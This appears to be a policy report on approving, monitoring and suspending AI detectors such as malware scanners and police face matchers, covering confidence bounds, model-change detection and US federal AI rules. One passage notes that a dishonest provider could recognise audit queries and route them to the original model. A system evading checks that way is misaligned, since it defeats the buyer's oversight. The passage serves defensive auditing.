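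If the company plants 20 files a day, it should expect about 10 misses a week at a miss rate of 7%, and about 20 if the rate doubles. Acting whenever a week has 17 or more misses would cause about one false alarm a year and catch a doubled rate within the first week about three times in four. Since planted threats tend to be easier to detect than real ones, the company should treat the measured miss rate as an underestimate, and occasionally commission a more realistic attack to estimate the difference.

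Monitoring also requires collecting the results. In 2016, GAO found that airports had not sent all their projected-threat results to TSA's national database, which limited TSA's ability to use them in training.

TSA can't use live explosives or even simulants to test its detectors at airports, so it measures components instead, such as the quality of a scanner's images. A blurrier image shows that the scanner has deteriorated, but not how many bombs it would miss. In February 2026, GAO was still waiting for the results of such tests on two kinds of scanner.

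### When the provider changes the model

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in 2022 that a third of the machine-learning services they tested had changed significantly. In 2023 they asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The older version almost always answered "prime" and the newer one "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. A set of reference inputs for a detector should therefore include both threats and harmless items. Otherwise a shifted threshold could be mistaken for a large improvement or decline in accuracy.

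Buyers can often ask for a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change. Pinning suits a face matcher better than a malware detector, because new malware appears constantly and Kan and colleagues found that detectors need regular retraining to keep up. A buyer of malware detection could pin each version for a few weeks while testing the next one in shadow mode.

The contract should also require notice of changes. A workable clause might give the buyer 30 days' notice of a new version, access to both versions during that time, and the right to return to the old one. For urgent security updates, which can't wait 30 days, the provider could notify the buyer within a day. The clause should cover changes to filters, thresholds and standing instructions as well as weights.

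Notice clauses can't cover changes the provider didn't plan, so a buyer needs its own way to detect them. Anthropic did not know about its server bugs when they began. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Re-running saved inputs is usually enough to check an ordinary detector, as it was at delivery. Language models are harder to check because their answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The log-probability study therefore sent each model the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of its most likely first words. It averaged each word's log probability over 24 queries and compared this with the average over the next 24. It flagged a suspected change when the typical difference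 exceeded 1.0 and was also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. At GPT-4.1's prices, these hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the next cheapest method tested.

The 37 suspected changes amount to about one per service every 14 months. None occurred in the 19 OpenAI services. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37, so the real rate may be higher or lower. The method also needs the provider to disclose probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, did so.

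In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect model changes without the probabilities. When a model's randomness is set to the minimum, most inputs always produce the same first word. For a few "border inputs", two words are almost exactly tied for most likely, and the answer varies from one query to the next. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find border inputs, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that received different answers. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The buyer then resends the border inputs on a schedule and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

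Neither method shows whether a change made the model worse, so a warning should lead to a labelled test. A dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test queries and send them to the original model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. A query of "x" sent every hour would be easy to spot. Ordinary-looking inputs mixed into normal traffic are safer. The buyer should also spread them over separate sessions. In Anthropic's incident, follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a tester who stayed in one session on a healthy server could have missed the problem.

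Reference inputs also help to explain drift. If live scores have changed but reference scores have not, the live inputs have probably changed. If both have changed, the buyer should suspect a change in the model.

### What should trigger a fresh review

Some changes affect only part of the evidence behind an approval, so the organisation can repeat the relevant checks instead of starting again.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
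|---|---|
| New version | Reference inputs, labelled tests for each class of threat, and new attacks |
| New threshold | Both error rates on recent data, and the staff's workload |
| New place | The estimate of the base rate, and a limited trial on site |
| New use | The whole review, beginning with the operating domain |
| Larger or different watchlist | False alarm rates, overall and by group |
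| Rising errors | More planted threats, then labelled tests of whatever has got worse |
| Newly published attack | Red-teaming with that attack |
| Time since the last review | Labelled tests on recent inputs |

Total detections aren't enough to judge a new version, because they can hide new misses. Suppose the old version caught 930 of 1,000 malicious files and the new one catches 935, including 25 that the old one missed, but misses 20 that the old one caught. If all 20 are password-protected archives, attackers can use such archives to get malware past the new version, and the company should keep the old version or block these archives until the vendor fixes the problem.

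The time limit should depend on how fast the threats change. TSA now plans to review each screening technology every two to three years. Drebin's steep decline suggests that this would be far too slow for Android malware.

A repeat test should use the same tolerable failure rate and range of inputs as the original. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, it then either confirms or defeats the earlier certificate. An organisation that has come to depend on a detector will be tempted to relax the standard. Wilding and Boffey report that the bias in Britain's national police face search had been known for over a year before the Home Office admitted it, but that the forces that wanted more leads successfully argued against a measure that addressed it. Somebody who isn't judged by the number of leads should have the power to keep a safeguard in place.

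### What should trigger suspension

Confidence bounds can help a company decide when to investigate a detector and when to suspend it. Suppose the mail company tolerates a miss rate of 10% and plants 600 files a month. If the detector misses 42 of them, the upper confidence bound is 9.0%, and the approval stands. If it misses 54, the upper bound is 11.2%. The results no longer show that the detector meets the standard, so the company should investigate. If it misses 78, the lower confidence bound, the lowest rate still consistent with the results, is 10.8%. The detector has almost certainly failed the standard, and the company should suspend it.

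A detector that still misses only 7% would cross the first of these lines by chance in about one month in five, so the company should begin its investigation by planting more files. At that miss rate, the detector would be extremely unlikely to cross the second line by chance.

Other events justify suspension without any statistics, such as the discovery of a method that others can repeat to get threats past the detector, evidence of a backdoor, or serious harm to someone the safeguards should have protected. The organisation should also suspend a high-stakes detector if it can no longer monitor it, for example because the logs have stopped or the provider has replaced the model without notice.

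The rules should set out what has to happen before the detector is used again. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that the day after the pause in Essex became public, the force was preparing to resume, having revised its policies and updated the software. The study that prompted the pause tested the earlier version, so it can't show whether the update fixed the problem. Checking that requires a new test with enough people from each group to detect a difference of the size the study found.

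Suspending a model can itself be dangerous. If the mail company switched off a detector that misses 13% of malicious files, it would let in the other 87% as well. The company needs a fallback it has already tested, such as its old scanner combined with a temporary block on risky file types. The suspended detector can run in shadow mode to provide evidence for the next review.

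## How the stakes should set the depth of review

The mail company suspends its detector when it is clearly missing more than 10% of malicious files. To set that limit, the company has to decide how much harm it will accept, which a test can't determine. An airport that screens for bombs would decide differently. The same judgement should determine how many tests a review needs, how much access to demand and who should carry it out.

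### Evidence and the cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A sample can't fully prove either claim, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Most of us would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake about it could kill people. Rudner concluded that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, even if they only follow the custom of using 95% confidence.

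*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to pet monkeys, and evidence that is good enough for the monkeys may be too weak for the children. A scientist who gives a single verdict on whether the batch is safe will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

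Jeffrey's advice works well for a laboratory that tests face matchers, because the laboratory can't know whether a customer will use the software to sort photographs or to arrest people. It should publish error rates at several thresholds and avoid verdicts such as "fit for police use".

Some value judgements remain even then. Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the risk of error, which philosophers call inductive risk, also matters when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. For example, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false claims of an effect but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as a larger one, reduces both errors. The BBC reported that the Metropolitan Police called the racial imbalance in their ten false alerts not statistically significant. A significance test rarely finds a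 bias that doesn't exist, but with so few alerts it easily misses a real one. Officials who see only the conclusion can't weigh these two risks, so the reviewer should explain them.

Vendors make similar choices before a review begins. Developers train a classifier by minimising a total penalty for its errors, and *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) argues that they need social value judgements to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error. A buyer with only query access receives a model already trained with those penalties, and should ask the vendor what they were.

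Philosophers still disagree about whether social values belong in the standards for accepting scientific claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, while *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) argues for keeping social values out. A buyer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because approving a detector is a decision to act, and even Jeffrey thought such decisions depend on values.

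### When to act on an alarm

The stakes affect when staff should act on an alarm, and separately how sure the organisation should be of the detector's error rates. The rule for acting on alarms is simple. Suppose a flagged input has a probability *p* of being a real threat. If staff act on it, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − *p*) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of one false alarm. If they ignore it, the expected cost of a miss is *p* × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

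*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If missing a wanted person is four times as bad as stopping an innocent one, officers should act when the probability of a correct match is above 20%. Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the formula for this threshold in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* and give the example of a passenger who carries a bomb onto a flight. If missing the bomb is 10,000 times as bad as searching an innocent passenger, staff should search anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of carrying one.

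The costs can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) considers a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. For a $100 payment, a false alarm therefore costs $22 and a miss costs $120, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $10,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 2%.

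Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A police force might count an arrest as a benefit of acting on an alert, then count the same arrest again as a loss if officers ignore the alert. In the example with a 20% threshold, this would double the cost of a miss and lower the threshold to 11%, so officers would stop more innocent people.

The formula also needs a probability, and most detectors produce only a score. Ling and Sheng describe a way around this. The user tries many thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, which requires only that the detector rank threats above harmless inputs. A threshold chosen this way suits the base rate in that data. If the base rate changes and nothing else does, Elkan's correction amounts to

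new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose one in 1,000 people on a high street is on the watchlist, and a certain score there means a 90% chance of a correct match. At a station where only one person in 100,000 is on the list, the same score means about an 8% chance. That score justifies a stop on the high street, but officers at the station should not stop someone with the same score unless they have other evidence.

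### How sure to be of the error rates

When the stakes are high, it can be right to act on weak alarms while still requiring strong evidence about how well the detector works. A guard at an airport weapons scanner should search a bag on slight suspicion, because a search takes a minute and a missed gun can kill. The scanner may be worth buying even if nearly all its alarms are false. But the airport needs to be very sure of the miss rate, because it relies on the scanner whenever there is no alarm.

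Kaur applies the same cost reasoning to the decision to release a model. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model makes sense only when the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1 to *L*. If those odds were *O*₀ before testing, the tests have to multiply them by no more than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

A regulator who considers releasing an unacceptable model 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unacceptable, needs evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold. If an unacceptable model fails once in 1,000 uses and an acceptable one fails half as often, that takes 9,204 tests without a failure. A regulator who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model is unacceptable needs about 12,000.

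The number of tests grows with the logarithm of *L*, so people who disagree about how harmful a bad release is compared with a delay may still roughly agree on how much testing to do. Someone who considers a bad release only ten times as harmful as a delay still needs half as many tests as the regulator who chose 100. The failure rate matters far more, because ruling out failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

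### What makes the stakes high

The stakes depend on how easily an error can be reversed as well as how severe it is. A severe error that somebody can quickly reverse may do less harm than a mild one that lasts. If a malware detector wrongly quarantines an invoice, an analyst can release it when the recipient asks, but if it deletes the only copy, the company can't recover the file. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the error. If a face search wrongly links someone to a crime, that person may spend months under investigation without learning why.

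The number of decisions matters because rare errors add up. At a wrongful-stop rate of one in 100,000 scans, cameras that scan a million faces a year lead to about ten wrongful stops, and cameras that scan ten million lead to about 100. The authority has to decide whether to limit the yearly total or each passer-by's risk. If it limits the total, the force needs stronger evidence every time it adds cameras, but if it limits only the risk per person, wrongful stops can grow tenfold without anyone approving the increase.

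A mail company suffers most of the harm from its own detector's errors, so it can reasonably decide how many to tolerate. A police force gets the credit for arrests while passers-by suffer the wrongful stops, so it will be tempted to give those stops too little weight. Somebody answerable to the public should set the limit for the police. *Bounding the Black Box* recommends putting the tolerable failure rate and the reasons for it in the certification record, where the people affected can contest them.

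The review should also reflect what an attacker could gain. The man who used wigs to fool an American identity check hoped to steal $2.5 million, and a two-day red-teaming exercise is a poor imitation of someone with that much to gain. The detector may also change how people behave. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) shows that when people adjust to a classifier, the best rule is sometimes a "negative threshold", which reverses the usual one. A security team can't simply apply this by clearing the most suspicious files, but the result suggests that costs estimated from past behaviour may be wrong once people know about the detector.

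Having operators check a system's alerts lowers the stakes only if they reject false alarms in time to prevent harm. If they approve nearly every alert, the organisation should review the system as if it acted automatically.

A buyer should review the detector at the depth that the most worrying of these factors requires, and explain any reduction. Averaging scores for the factors would be a mistake, because a small number of decisions doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable to the person who suffers it.

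### Failure targets in aviation

Aircraft engineers have decades of experience matching evidence to severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers to sort possible failures by their worst effects and sets a maximum rate for each category. The figures below, from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), are orders of magnitude.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
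|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a target of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

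The FAA also requires more work for more severe failures. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor ones. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence that the manufacturer developed them carefully, and it requires more rigorous development when a failure could be more severe. A buyer who can only query a detector has no such evidence, which is a good reason to demand access to documentation for more dangerous uses.

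The FAA also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on the crew to deal with a failure. The manufacturer has to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If it can't, it has to change the system or the task. A police force could use the same test for its operators. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, but a police force can measure how often its operators err by planting false matches.

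The comparison with aviation fails where there is an adversary, because an adversary looks for weak points. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of such events excludes sabotage. Suppose one person a year tries to get a weapon past a scanner that misses 10% of weapons. On average, one attempt succeeds every ten years. If someone then finds a way to pack a weapon that gets through half the time, and 20 people a year copy it, an average of ten will succeed every year, a hundredfold increase with no change to the scanner.

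Jeffrey discussed a cautious rule called minimax, which tells the decision-maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He rejected it as a general rule because it treats nature as a malevolent opponent who knows what we fear, but he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise and said that nobody had worked out when. The rule fits this situation because attackers are such opponents, so a buyer has good reason to judge a detector by the kind of threat it misses most often.

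The FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic does carry over well. The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is. A company that follows this rule will assume that its malware detector will one day miss a file, so it will keep backups that the malware can't reach.

### One face matcher in three uses

Suppose a police force wants to use the same face matcher in three ways. An analyst could use it to sort photographs, looking first at the faces most similar to a suspect's. Officers in the street could use its alerts to decide whom to stop. Or the matcher could lock a station gate when it finds a match, holding the person until officers arrive.

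An analyst can check one more photograph in a few seconds, so checking is worthwhile even when the chance of a match is well below 1%. The main danger is that the matcher ranks the right person so low that the analyst gives up before reaching them. The force might accept this in 5% of searches. A test of 500 searches with at most 16 such misses would support that limit at 95% confidence. This use is low-stakes only if investigators look for other evidence before they act on the analyst's choice. The British police inspectorate found that some don't, and in a force where this happens, a match may lead almost directly to an arrest.

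For street stops, suppose the cameras will scan ten million faces a year and the authority will accept at most ten wrongful stops. The tolerable rate is one in a million, and about three million scans without a wrongful stop would support that rate at 95% confidence. Until the force has measured how many false alerts its officers reject, it should count every false alert as a wrongful stop. The limit of ten could mean a yearly average or a maximum for any one year. A system that averages ten wrongful stops a year will exceed ten in about two years out of five. To have a 95% chance of staying within ten in any one year, the average can't be above 6.2, which raises the number of scans needed without a wrongful stop to about 4.9 million.

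The locking gate deprives people of their freedom before anyone has checked the match. If the authority would accept one wrongful detention in ten million scans, the force needs 30 million scans without a failure. It might settle on the following standard:

| | Ordering photographs | Prompting a street stop | Detaining automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Right person ranked too low in 5% of searches | 10 wrongful stops in 10 million scans | 1 wrongful detention in 10 million scans |
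| Performance tests | 500 searches, at most 16 misses | 3 million clean scans, with separate results for each group | 30 million clean scans, with separate results for each group |
| Robustness tests and red-teaming | Blurred and old pictures | Crowds, bad light, disguises and close relatives | The same, plus attempts to get an innocent person detained |
| Access | Query access | Query and documentation access | White-box and documentation access, and a copy the force runs itself |
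| Reviewer | Police staff outside the investigating team | A laboratory the vendor doesn't choose | Two independent laboratories, with public approval of their findings |
| Trial | One month beside the existing method | Shadow mode, then a few sites, with volunteers on the watchlist | A year of prompting stops, with the gate unlocked |
| Monitoring | Sample of searches every quarter | Every wrongful stop, plus planted matches each month | Every detention as it happens, and suspension after one error |

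The entries are judgements, and another authority could defend different ones. The limits are demanding by present standards. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year with over three million scans, and officers stopped six of the people involved. That is about 20 wrongful stops per ten million scans, with an upper bound of 39, so the force would fail this standard for street stops. An authority that thinks 20 is acceptable can choose a higher limit, but it should do so before the review and give its reasons.

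The evidence is even further from justifying automatic detention. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the Croydon trial scanned 470,000 faces without a wrongful arrest. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a rate as high as 64 wrongful arrests per ten million scans. Officers also checked the alerts in Croydon, so we can't tell from the trial what would have happened with an automatic gate.

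### Acceptance criteria and the safety case

A limit is useful only if the authority writes it down as an acceptance criterion before testing. For street stops, the criterion should define a wrongful stop and give the limit, the confidence level, the size of the watchlist and the places where the cameras will run. *Bounding the Black Box* compares this with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Under that standard, engineers set the required level of safety before design begins, because that level determines what evidence they will need. Nobody can infer the criterion from how the model performs, and the paper argues that authorities should not let the developer set it.

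The reviewer can then assemble the evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim for street stops would be that the cameras cause at most ten wrongful stops in ten million scans. It depends on several others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts are rare enough | Three million clean scans | Many scans of the same few people |
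| The live crowds resemble the test crowds | Trials at several kinds of site | A new site with worse light or a different population |
| The force uses the version that the reviewer tested | Matching cryptographic hashes | An unannounced update |
| Staff will notice if errors increase | Records of every stop, and planted matches | Missing records |

Setting out the argument this way makes it harder to overlook a gap because one number elsewhere is impressive. Three million clean scans support only the claim about false alerts for the version tested, and the main claim fails if the vendor has since replaced that version. Kaur also suggests checking that a safety case never claims more confidence than all its evidence together could support, but is unsure whether this would work in practice, since real safety cases combine numbers with qualitative arguments. It is still useful for a reviewer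 to ask whether a confident conclusion meets this standard.

### When the evidence falls short

If the force can't collect three million clean scans, it can narrow how it uses the system. The false alarm rate falls roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so a list of 1,800 people wanted for violent crimes should produce about a tenth as many false alerts as a list of 18,000. The shorter list leaves out people whom it would be less harmful to miss. *Bounding the Black Box* also recommends a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback in conditions the evidence doesn't cover. For street cameras, that could mean suppressing all alerts in heavy rain.

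An independent check can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose at most one scan in 100,000 produces a false alert, and a second check wrongly confirms at most one false alert in ten. Together, these limits mean at most one wrongful stop in a million scans. To support both limits with 95% confidence overall, the force needs about 369,000 scans without a false alert, compared with three million without the second check, and 36 false alerts that the second check rejects without a mistake.

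The 36 false alerts must come from the matcher itself, because faces that fool one system often fool another. The force can get them by lowering the threshold during a test. These pairs will look less alike than those that pass the normal threshold, so the force should also add the closest lookalikes it can find, including siblings.

A staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. If the force scans only a million faces in its first year, a limit of ten wrongful stops allows a rate of one in 100,000. Supporting that rate takes about 300,000 scans without a false alert. If the first year passes without a false alert, the force has a total of 1.3 million such scans, which can support a little over four million scans the next year. This reasoning holds only if the software, the watchlist and the kinds of site stay the same. A staged release also exposes the first people scanned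 to a higher risk than later ones, so the authority should use it only for errors that officers can quickly correct.

Each stage also needs an end date, or a trial can become permanent because nobody decided to end it.

The authority should sometimes refuse approval. A force that scans ten million faces a year would need three years to collect 30 million clean scans for the locking gate, and the vendor would probably update the software long before then. Having an officer check each match before the gate locks makes the problem much easier, but the system then no longer detains people automatically. An authority that goes ahead anyway should name the person who accepted the higher risk.

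### What waiting costs

An effective detector could be preventing harm during the time it spends under review. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition in a year. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. A force with similar results that spent four months in shadow mode would forgo about 320 arrests, at least 80 of them connected with such violence.

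This is a serious loss, but the true figure is probably lower. Some of these people would walk past the cameras again after the trial, and officers would find others without cameras. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* mentions a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years for failing to appear in court over an assault. Police may well not have caught her without the cameras, but another four months would have mattered little. They also arrested a man wanted for rape over an incident in November, and a delay in his case could have mattered a great deal. In other deployments, waiting may do no harm. According to Big Brother Watch, the London railway trial had not produced one correct alert by June 2026.

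Kaur's ratio *L* already includes the harm from delay. If waiting is more harmful than the authority first thought, *L* falls and the review can be shorter. In Kaur's example, making delay ten times as harmful halves the number of tests. The authority can also reduce the delay by running several checks at once, or by starting with a small live trial at the sites likely to benefit most.

A detector that fails its acceptance criterion may still be better than what the organisation uses now. Suppose the mail company allows a detector to miss at most 5% of malware, the new detector misses 7%, and the old scanner misses 15%. Keeping the old scanner would let in more than twice as much malware as switching to the new detector. The company should test both on the same files and use the better one while it looks for a way to meet the limit.

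This argument works only when the new system replaces the old one. Street cameras usually add to what officers already do. They examine millions of people whom no officer would have considered stopping, so total wrongful stops may rise even if the alerts are more accurate than officers' suspicions. A force making the comparison should count stops prompted by officers and stops prompted by alerts, both before and after it introduces the cameras.

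If it seems absurd to call a missed suspect exactly four times as bad as a wrongful stop, the organisation can use a range instead. If reasonable people put the ratio anywhere between 2 and 10, the threshold for acting lies between 9% and 33%. Officers should then act on an alert with a 60% chance of being right and ignore one with a 5% chance, whichever ratio in that range is correct. The choice of ratio matters only for alerts that fall between the two thresholds.

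A force that sets an alert threshold is judging how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful stop, even if it never puts numbers on either. If its weakest alerts have a 10% chance of being right, it is treating a miss as at least nine times as bad, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Rudner warned that scientists who make such value judgements unconsciously leave part of their method out of control.

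People can still go wrong if they treat the numbers as the whole case. The FAA has used failure probabilities since 1982, but it intends them to supplement engineering judgement. It regards meeting them as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. A face matcher might pass three million scans and still be unfit for street stops if, for example, a red team found that a printed mask reliably triggers an alert for somebody else.

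## What laws and government policies require

A police force could voluntarily adopt a standard like the one for the three uses of a face matcher. Legal requirements depend on the country, whether the buyer is a public body, and what the model detects. Governments have mostly specified who must carry out a review and who signs it, but they have seldom set limits on how often a model may be wrong.

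### US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses.

A use is high-impact if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to things such as housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; or strategic assets, including sensitive and classified information. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews every output.

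Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact when the output is a principal basis for what they do. Several of these concern security:

- identifying suspects, matching faces or other biometrics, and detecting weapons or violent activity in law enforcement
- searching for one face among many in places open to the public
- controlling access to government facilities, or keeping them secure
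- assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay
- detecting fraud against government services

A weapons scanner at the door of a federal building is therefore presumed to be high-impact. To treat it as an ordinary tool, an official has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary. Malware detection is not on the list of presumed high-impact uses. An agency's mail scanner might still meet the definition of high-impact because it protects sensitive information, but officials don't have to justify deciding that it doesn't.

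A language model that ranks security alerts is harder to classify. An agency could argue that its analysts decide what counts as an intrusion and the ranking only helps them. But if nobody reads the alerts at the bottom of the queue, the ranking is the only decision made about them. Vought counts a model that "silently declines to take an action" among the risks of AI, which supports treating the ranking as high-impact.

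An agency must test a high-impact model and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the model, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. An agency without access to the source code, model or data must still test the model another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

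The memorandum offers these two methods as equal alternatives, although a vendor that runs the test itself can study the files or use a better model than the one it sells. It doesn't set a number of tests, a confidence level or a maximum error rate. The tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", but an agency could run 50 searches, see no errors and say it had tested its face matcher, when the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). Agencies are only "encouraged", where practicable, to follow some of the most useful advice, which is to document where the training data came from and to check that the vendor hasn't trained on the test data.

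Each impact assessment needs an independent reviewer who works for the agency and did not help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's written comments before signing, but can sign even if the comments are critical. Vought also encourages agencies to give the job of signing to whoever is accountable for the programme's results. That person knows how a delay would affect the programme, but may also be the one who most wants the system approved.

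Agencies can avoid some or all of the safeguards by running a pilot or obtaining a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable. Since the memorandum doesn't define "limited", a pilot could scan many faces before anyone had to complete an impact assessment. The chief AI officer can grant a waiver if a safeguard would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as the law allows.

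Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards, though Vought encourages them to. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes computer systems used for intelligence work and for commanding troops. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the New York police when they tested weapons scanners in the subway.

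### A face recognition app and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses complied, and they had to safely stop any that didn't. One of the most disputed of these uses is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration officers use to photograph people and search government records for their faces.

The Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the app's vendor in the AI inventory it published in January 2026, according to *Wired*. Two of the department's agencies, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), listed the app as deployed and high-impact. CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring. ICE was still developing its monitoring and had not finished its impact assessment, even though its officers had been using the app since May 2025.

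Memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to assess a system before deploying it, but it also gave them a year to document their compliance. A grace period makes sense for systems that were already running in April 2025, since stopping them all at once could have done harm. But it also applied to new tools such as Mobile Fortify, which ICE officers received about seven weeks after the memorandum came out. Officers could therefore use it on the public for months before anyone had finished assessing it.

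In January 2026, 404 Media reported that officers had photographed a detained woman twice with the app, which returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but a reviewer with only query access could have estimated how often this happens by photographing several hundred volunteers twice each, outdoors with an ordinary phone, and counting the pairs that returned different names. NEC's algorithms do well in NIST's tests, but those tests don't use photos that officers take of unwilling people on the street.

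Officers may not catch many of these errors themselves. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee they treated an apparent match as "definitive", and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated the person was not a citizen. If officers follow that rule, the app needs as thorough a review as a system that acts automatically.

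The public could learn from the inventory that ICE hadn't finished its assessment, but not how often the app is wrong, because M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their test results. An agency can therefore report full compliance without giving outsiders enough information to judge the quality of its evidence.

### National security systems

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed new instructions for the systems that M-25-21 leaves out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

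NSPM-11 requires "rigorous" testing and directs agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a stronger version of the notice clause that any buyer of a remote model should want. However, a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault may not be free to switch the model off.

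The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by 3 September. It should be as consistent with M-25-21 as is "appropriate", so the safeguards for civilian agencies could still be extended to military and intelligence systems. Officials also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation to the White House for review. Publication comes later and only "where appropriate", and some of the methods may be classified, so the lack of a public document wouldn't show that officials had missed the deadline.

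Agencies had the same 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in the newest models quickly. The memorandum does not require them to wait for the test methods before using the faster process.

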